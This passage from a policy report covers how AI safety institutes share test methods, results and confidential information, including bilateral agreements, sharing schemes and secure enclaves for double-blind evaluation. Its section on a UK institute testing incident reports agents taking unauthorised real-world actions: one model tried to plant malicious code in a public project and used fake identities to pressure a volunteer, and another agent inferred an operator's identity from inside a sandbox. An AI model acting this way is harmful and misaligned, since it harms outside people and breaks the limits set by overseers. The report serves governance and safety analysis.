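The members also got no practice in handling confidential information. None of them had to store a model with reduced safeguards, finish testing within a few days of access, or withhold a finding while a developer fixed a flaw. Excellent work on Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't show that an institute would be careful with a confidential model.

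The three institutes in the pilot resolved their disagreements by exchanging code, logs and transcripts. With an unreleased model, they might have needed the developer's permission to do that. This is the most serious limit, because the method that worked well on Llama could be forbidden in the cases where an error would be most dangerous.

### Britain's arrangements with Germany and Canada

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. These vary considerably, and they can go further than the Network because only two governments have to agree.

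Germany's National Security Council formally decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI safety and security institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). That month, in the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce), Britain and Germany agreed that governments needed an "up to date understanding" of what advanced systems can do. They promised to "share best practice on AI evaluation", including on the implications for cybersecurity, and to exchange "knowledge and expertise".

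In their statement, the British and German governments made a promise about methods and did not mention test results, access to models or confidential information. This is understandable, since the German institute was only just starting and needed British experience more than confidential information. The governments also recognised the powers of the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator. If Britain later sent Germany a developer's document, the company would want to know whether the AI Office could see it, and the statement doesn't settle that.

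The Canadian arrangement of October 2026 goes further. It renews a 2024 partnership with more emphasis on "sharing of information on frontier AI risks and capabilities" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Britain and Canada plan to hold regular exchanges on both subjects and to improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

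This names an actual route for sensitive material, which neither the Network's mission statement nor the German statement does. The Five Eyes governments have long passed secrets to one another under originator control. Britain could share a finding about a model's hacking ability that way without new computers or new rules.

The announcement does not define "sensitive reporting", which could mean intelligence about hostile states that use AI rather than test results. It does not mention developers, so it is unclear whether their consent would be needed or who would ask for it. The governments also do not say whether London and Ottawa could share a document sent this way with Washington. An intelligence channel may be awkward for the Canadian institute if the engineers who could use a result lack the clearance to read it.

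Britain's May 2026 memorandum with Australia falls between the two. The institutes aim to share "information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks", according to the Australian Government (2026). The table compares the published aims.

| Arrangement | Information to share | Testing together | Channel for sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, 2024 | Research and test results, "as appropriate" | Joint exercises possible | None named |
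| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Emerging capabilities and risks, testing practice | Joint research on testing methods | None listed among the aims |
| UK–Germany, June 2026 | Best practice, knowledge and expertise | Not mentioned | None named |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Frontier capabilities and risks, methods | Coordinated evaluations, to be explored | Five Eyes, where appropriate |

Even the Canadian partnership only commits the governments to "exploring" coordinated evaluations. Neither country has announced a test of an unreleased model under it.

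### Proposals for a stronger Network

Before the San Francisco meeting, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the Seoul statement set no specific goals or mechanisms for cooperation. At around the same time, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members choose urgent work that suits their skills and benefits from collaboration. It also called on them to agree on what companies' safety frameworks should contain and to identify the kinds of information they should share. More than a year later, what to share was still listed as an open question at the San Diego meeting, although the discussion there was about publication by evaluators in general.

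A permanent secretariat could help the Network make faster progress. The Network has had a chair and then a coordinator, and each time a member government did the job alongside its own work. A small staff could track which tests exist, which versions and translations are current, and which errors members have found. It could then have corrected the "encrypt.txt" mistake once for everyone. Storing confidential results at the secretariat would be unwise because it would create another target for thieves. The secretariat could instead keep a list of contacts and put members with questions in touch with the institute that has the answer.

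Members could also specialise. They already do to some extent, with Singapore leading on languages and fraud and Britain on hacking. This saves money and gives a small institute something to offer larger ones. The danger is that nobody checks the specialist's work. In the pilot, the institutes noticed the faulty Singaporean score only because two others had run the same test. A second institute should therefore repeat at least a sample of each specialist's tests.

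A channel for reporting incidents would be more ambitious. The Seoul statement mentioned monitoring safety incidents, but the four priorities agreed in San Francisco did not. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They thought the registry should eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters.

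The Network could do a small part of this sooner. If an agent escaped from a test in one country, the local institute could tell the others what kind of system it was, what it did and what signs to look for, without having to hand over the model or describe the flaw in detail. But even a short warning can identify the company or the victim, so the members would need to agree in advance on what it may contain.

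Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes' work with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so that more countries have a say in what evaluators measure and how (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). That would suit work on methods very well, but it would make confidential exchange harder, because developers would worry about how widely their information might spread.

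This is the main argument for limiting a broad Network to sharing methods. The risk of a leak also grows with each recipient. If, purely for illustration, each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a particular file in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two institutes holding the file and about 18% with all ten. The members also have different secrecy laws, and one has its AI testers inside a regulator. A developer might reasonably agree to share a document with the British and Canadian institutes but not with all ten members. If the Network insisted, the developer could stop giving the document to anyone.

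There is a reasonable fairness objection to sharing serious information only among close allies. Members with no frontier developer at home depend most on others for early warnings. Kenya, for example, would have helped write the tests without learning the next model's results, and might then question why it should keep contributing.

On balance, the case for sharing only methods is stronger, because a Network that demanded secrets would probably receive fewer of them. But it doesn't justify staying silent about serious dangers. An institute that finds one could ask the developer for permission to send all members a two-line warning, without the prompts or transcripts. A hospital in Nairobi could use that warning to start protecting its systems.

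## Deciding which partner may see what

An institute can share different things with different allies. A guide to writing good tests can go to the whole Network, while a list of ways to get past a company's filters might go to one close partner or to nobody. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way of sorting such items that helps an official decide how sensitive an item is, but gives less help in choosing who should receive it.

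### Three categories of information

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, wrote her scheme for the US and UK institutes because they had better access to leading developers than other members did. An official first considers whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security, whether the item contains a company's secrets, and what sharing it would achieve. The official then uses the answers to place the item in one of three categories.

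| Category | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | Unfinished research, detailed test methods, forecasts of abilities and risks, results on released models | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, company secrets such as model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

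Thurnherr sees three main benefits in sharing. If institutes agree on how to test, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to a country with weak standards. Openness also reassures countries that have no frontier developer and depend on others to manage the risk. Finally, partners who know what the British and Americans have already done can add to it instead of repeating it.

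The main risks of sharing are that information will leak and that developers will supply less of it. A leak could give criminals the special techniques that testers use to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Even a test result by itself could show a rival which line of research is worth pursuing.

Thurnherr mentions three further problems but leaves them out of the scheme. Sharing takes staff time, a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it, and institutes that all work the same way may make the same mistakes. The last problem deserves more weight. Thurnherr lists testing software among her "No Brainers", but if ten institutes use the same program, a fault in how it reads answers could distort all ten sets of scores, and there would be no independent scores to reveal it.

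### Four items under the scheme

A test method could fall into either of two categories. Advice on which models to test and how to report the results can go to everyone. A complete set of instructions, with the tasks and the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability, is in the "Gray Area" because it would also help an attacker. The scheme omits another risk, which is that a leak can spoil a test even when the questions are harmless.

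Thurnherr also puts a score for a model already on sale in the "Gray Area", because the developer could resent an institute that passed on results without asking, especially detailed ones. A single percentage is therefore easier to share than the transcripts behind it. If the institute has already published the score, it doesn't need to decide whether to share it.

A score for an unreleased model is "High Trust" information until the day of the launch, when it moves to the "Gray Area". That rule is clear, but it delays the information until it is less useful. An ally that hears of a new hacking ability two weeks before the launch can repair some of its systems in time. The three benefits Thurnherr develops concern long-term cooperation, so an urgent warning would have to count as "otherwise beneficial", a phrase from a note to her decision chart.

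The scheme is least clear about safeguard weaknesses, such as a prompt that gets past a company's filter for questions about viruses. None of the three lists includes them. The closest entry is a report of a cyber incident at a developer, which Thurnherr would keep from the Network because it could reveal the company's vulnerabilities. An institute that found a safeguard weakness on its own might argue that the weakness was not the company's secret, but a leak would still help people misuse the model.

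The most important fact about a safeguard weakness is whether the developer has fixed it. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent. A description of those flaws would have been dangerous before the fix and much less so afterwards, although it might still have helped someone attack a rival's product. Thurnherr's scheme distinguishes between before and after a launch but does not account for whether a flaw has been fixed.

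Thurnherr acknowledged that her categories are broad and need dividing further. She also expected the scheme to need frequent changes, for instance if the US or UK institute lost its information advantage. The UK institute partly lost its advantage in 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States. It then had to persuade others that it was a safe recipient, which a scheme written for suppliers of information doesn't cover.

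### Sorting partners as well as information

Thurnherr mostly treats the Network as a single recipient in her scheme. She allows sharing with "specific trusted allies" but doesn't define them. Adan and colleagues pay more attention to the recipients. They adapted their list of safe items from Thurnherr's, then unpublished, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support for the list.

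Adan and colleagues suggest three levels of membership. Core members would have established institutes, strong cybersecurity and access to everything that circulates in the Network. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would see selected material. Observers, who could include companies and universities, would join particular projects. Adan and colleagues would be stricter about tests that touch on national security, and might limit even the methods to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitable security.

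They are somewhat more open than Thurnherr to sharing test results. They think institutes should share some results so that other institutes without access to a model can still learn about its risks, though they accept that developers may then agree to fewer tests. They would rather withhold details of a system's architecture and techniques for drawing out its abilities. They also want the Network to develop secure protocols for exchanging information, and compare these to arrangements between national financial intelligence units, which the Financial Action Task Force, an international body, helps support.

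Existing intelligence ties are a convenient basis for choosing partners because the governments already have cleared staff and secure channels. But these ties reflect old alliances more than the ability to test AI. Singapore led several of the Network's exercises but is outside the Five Eyes, so a rule that counted only Five Eyes members would exclude one of the Network's most capable members. Intelligence ties also don't guarantee access. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, yet the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

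An official also needs more than the membership levels to decide whether to send a particular file. The levels reflect how developed an institute is, but a large, experienced institute can still have poor security or plan to use what it learns against the developer.

### What trust consists of

Trust between institutes has at least five parts, and a partner can be strong in some and weak in others.

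Secure handling is the ability to protect information from thieves and from the recipient's own mistakes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk in outside testing. An outsider could steal a model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or find a way past its safeguards. Someone could also expose information by accident, steal a tester's login details, or keep access after the test has ended. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, received funding from Google. It deals with private evaluators rather than regulators, but most of these risks also apply to a government institute.

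Not every item carries all seven risks. A partner that holds only a one-page summary can't leave a login open or lose the model's weights, so it is reasonable to demand less security from a partner that receives only scores than from one that will test the model. Hurel and colleagues base their recommendations on principles such as giving access only to people who need it and only for a limited time. A small institute can do both without an expensive building.

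Legal protection matters when someone leaks the information or requests it under a freedom of information law. Secrecy laws differ even between Britain and the United States, so the sender needs to know whether the recipient could refuse such a request. A partner with secure computers may still have to release a file if no exemption in its law covers it.

Staff vetting reduces the chance that an employee will sell information or give it to a hostile state, but it is less useful against ordinary commercial conflicts. The UK institute, AISI, reported that by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Such experience improves the tests, but a developer may wonder whether a tester who came from a competitor will go back there. Background checks typically look for crime, debt and foreign pressure, not for where someone might work next. Temporarily barring recruits from work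 involving their former employer's competitors would address that worry more directly, although a small institute may not have enough specialists to do so.

Respect for originator control is hard to verify because a sender rarely sees what a recipient forwards. The sender has to rely on the recipient's past conduct and on clear instructions. When an ally sends a file to another country's institute, its instructions should specify whether that country's ministers, police or intelligence agencies may read it, since other parts of government may be involved in the institute's work. When the US institute tested o1 in 2024, for example, experts from two American security agencies reviewed transcripts of the hacking tests.

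Finally, the sender needs to be confident about why the recipient wants the information. An ally might use a finding to repair its hospitals' computers or check its own tests, but it might also use it to help its own companies or write new rules. The UK's institute is not a regulator, but the government planned from the beginning for its research to inform policy and provide technical tools for regulation.

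### When the recipient can punish the developer

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under that law, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

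Suppose a developer tells the UK institute that its new filter misses one in twenty questions about dangerous viruses. The institute can use this to help find and close the gap. If the institute passes the figure to the EU AI Office, it could prompt an investigation. A developer that expects this has a reason to tell the institute less, which would leave both the institute and the AI Office worse off.

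Regulators also have duties of confidentiality. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs, and the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets. Regulators in other fields routinely handle confidential material. Medicines regulators, for example, see unpublished trial results and details of how companies make their drugs. The EU's AI Office may even offer stronger legal protection than an institute that relies on a non-binding memorandum.

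This reply deals with leaks, but the developer's main worry is that a regulator can act on a document even while keeping it secret from everyone else. The AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange information with national authorities and, under confidentiality arrangements, with regulators outside the EU. A sender that insists on originator control would have to reconcile its conditions with those powers in an agreement with the Commission.

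The worry is smaller for a model already on sale in Europe, because the AI Office can demand information about it from the developer. An ally's report would mainly help the Office decide what to ask for. If the model is unreleased, the Office could learn something from the report that it had no other way of knowing.

A limit on how regulators may use shared information would help more than another promise of secrecy. One example is the proposed Australian rule, which would stop regulators from imposing penalties on the basis of certain disclosures. The limit should have an exception for serious and immediate danger, since a regulator that knows a model is about to cause great harm should not have to ignore it. Without such a limit, it seems sensible to share methods and published results freely with the AI Office but to ask the developer before sharing anything it disclosed in confidence.

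Like the AI Office, the US institute is close to enforcement powers, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. If the UK institute warned its American counterpart that a model was unusually good at hacking, the department could use the warning to justify new export controls, and British testers might then lose access to the model. There is no public sign that this has happened, but a careful British official would consider the risk before sharing such a warning.

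### The UK institute's testing incident

The best public evidence on secure handling comes from an accident at the UK institute. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them access to the open internet and turning off the developers' filters against misuse.

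In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break into its internal systems.

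Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI contacted the affected parties and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It planned an independent review by METR and paused its riskiest hacking tests. When it resumed most of its work, AISI reported that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

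There are several reasons to trust the institute. Its staff discovered the problem and contained it quickly. It then published its mistakes in some detail, which an organisation worried about its reputation might have avoided. It kept working on the case with the developers and followed up in late October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did (AISI, 2026). Anthropic did a separate analysis.

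Other testers had similar trouble. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as the UK institute. These cases make the British accident look less like unusual carelessness, but they don't reassure a developer deciding whom to trust.

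The same disclosure also gives reasons for doubt. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the traffic afterwards. The institute admitted it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means. In several cases, the agent failed only because the people it targeted were cautious.

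In April, AISI had already reported an experiment in which an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite the first set of countermeasures. The institute deserves credit for running and publishing the experiment, but the result was a reason to assume that more capable agents would also explore their surroundings.

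The institute did not report losing any developer's documents or model weights in July. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether it can protect confidential material, but better evidence about how quickly it notices something leaving its computers. Three days is a long time for the theft of a confidential file to go unnoticed, and a thief who copied one through an ordinary connection might not have set off the alarm that Tor did.

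*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next Mythos model was the first the company released without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic did not link that decision to the accident, and OpenAI's later cooperation over GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI, at least, still had confidence in the institute.

An ally comparing partners should also be careful about how it interprets a lack of reported incidents, since an institute that has never reported one may have better security than the British institute or may just have failed to notice an incident. Before sending anything dangerous, the ally would learn more by asking who watches the recipient's tests while they run, how quickly staff can cut off access, and when they last practised doing so.

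### Remote access and bare conclusions

Partners can also reduce how much trust they need. The simplest way is remote access, which keeps the model on the developer's computers and lets the developer cut off the testers at any time. The main remaining dangers are a stolen login, an account left open by mistake, and leaks of what the testers learn.

Remote access protects the developer better than the tester. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer receives the test questions in readable form. The developer can promise not to record them, but a mistake could still put them into a later model's training data. Some tests are also impossible to run remotely because they examine or change the model's internal activity, which usually requires direct access to the weights.

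An institute could also send an ally only the result of a test. For example, the UK institute could tell its Canadian counterpart that a model, with its safeguards off, had broken into a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A leak of this result would not reveal the prompts or how the attack worked, and Canada could still warn its companies to repair weak systems.

Such a message must include enough detail about the test for the reader to interpret it, such as the number of attempts, the tools available and which safeguards were on. Even then, the recipient can't find errors like the one in Singapore's first mathematics score, which the institutes traced by reading the logs. One compromise would be to let a named expert from the allied institute read the transcripts at the first institute's office, without taking a copy. The expert could then check the result, and the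 transcripts could leak from only one place.

An evaluation's conclusion can be its most sensitive part. A rival developer would like to know that a competitor's unreleased model can find a new class of software flaw, even without proof. Removing the transcripts makes a leak less dangerous to the public, but an unreleased model's score still belongs in Thurnherr's "High Trust" category.

### Software that hides each side's secrets

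A more ambitious approach hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that in high-stakes tests, usually either the tester gives the developer the questions or the developer gives the tester the model's weights.

A secure enclave can avoid that choice. It is a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt the data in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues set out how a test works with PySyft, a free program from the non-profit OpenMined:

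1. The developer or the institute rents a suitable computer. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. Each side checks that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a dummy version of its material, so that the other can write code that will work with it.
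4. Both sides review and approve the code. Either may hide parts of its own, provided the software confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, which can't send data out.
5. The developer sends in the model and the institute sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, delivers the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signature. The protection could fail if the manufacturer and the company that owns the computer worked together to break it. A flaw in the software inside the enclave could also expose the secrets, so each side wants to inspect as much of that software as possible.

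The UK institute took part in an early trial with Anthropic and OpenMined in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used harmless stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%.

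The 2024 trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave, but it could not show that either would trust the enclave with something valuable. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a new product.

The US institute began this work later, through its March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined. NIST mentioned national security as a possible reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure were effects on workers and productivity. The announcement described planned research and reported no trial, so it shows only interest so far.

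In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, inside an enclave. These were the first trials with real secrets, and neither the US nor the UK institute took part. AVERI, an American organisation that works on auditing AI, used questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyber-attacks and other dangers, and had never been released or processed by any model. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

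According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. This is an advance on 2024 because both sides had secrets at stake. No government institute has publicly come closer to testing a company's model without either side revealing its secrets.

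The protection was still incomplete. Google could not remove all its private code from the model's software within the project, so the testers could not inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the model, owned the computers and ran the service that checked the enclave's signature. Enclaves are meant to protect users from an untrustworthy computer owner, and here the owner was the company under test. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that its role in the checking required additional trust. For a test that governments will rely on, a different company should own the computers and an independent party should check the signatures.

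Allied institutes could use the same method in several ways, though nobody appears to have tried them. Two institutes could each send private questions into one enclave and receive only their own results. They could also check, without revealing their scores for a model, whether those scores differed by more than, say, ten percentage points. If the scores differed by that much, it would be worth asking the developer for permission to compare transcripts.

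### What these means leave unsolved

A tester that uses an enclave still receives the model's answers, including any dangerous ones. In the 2026 trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the tester then has that explanation on its own computers and must protect it like any other secret.

A double-blind test is better for measuring a model than for fixing it, because a developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers can't learn from them until the institute reveals some. OpenAI could improve its safeguards in 2025 because the UK institute described their weaknesses to it in detail.

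Model size is another obstacle. The 2026 trial used a single advanced chip, while the largest models need many. Designers would have to encrypt the connections between the chips and prevent the timing of the traffic from revealing how the model works. The published trials also consisted of questions and answers. A hacking test in which an agent uses tools on a simulated network for hours would be harder to run inside an enclave that strictly limits what can go in and out.

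Lawyers and security staff still have to negotiate every arrangement. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was agreeing on contracts and reviewing code rather than computing power. They hope checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the lock symbol in a web browser. Until then, a small institute may find it easier to wait for a partner's summary.

None of these methods controls what a recipient does with a result. If the AI Office learned from a perfectly private test that a model was dangerous, it could still open an investigation. Software also cannot replace the developer's consent, because someone at the company has to put the model into the enclave.

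Political refusal is the hardest problem because it may have nothing to do with secrecy. The export controls of June 2026 applied even to remote use, and one reason given for the September request was to secure American systems first. With an enclave, Washington could be confident that the British would not copy a model, but the enclave could not change who learned about the model's dangers first. It would, however, make it harder to refuse an ally by citing the risk of theft.
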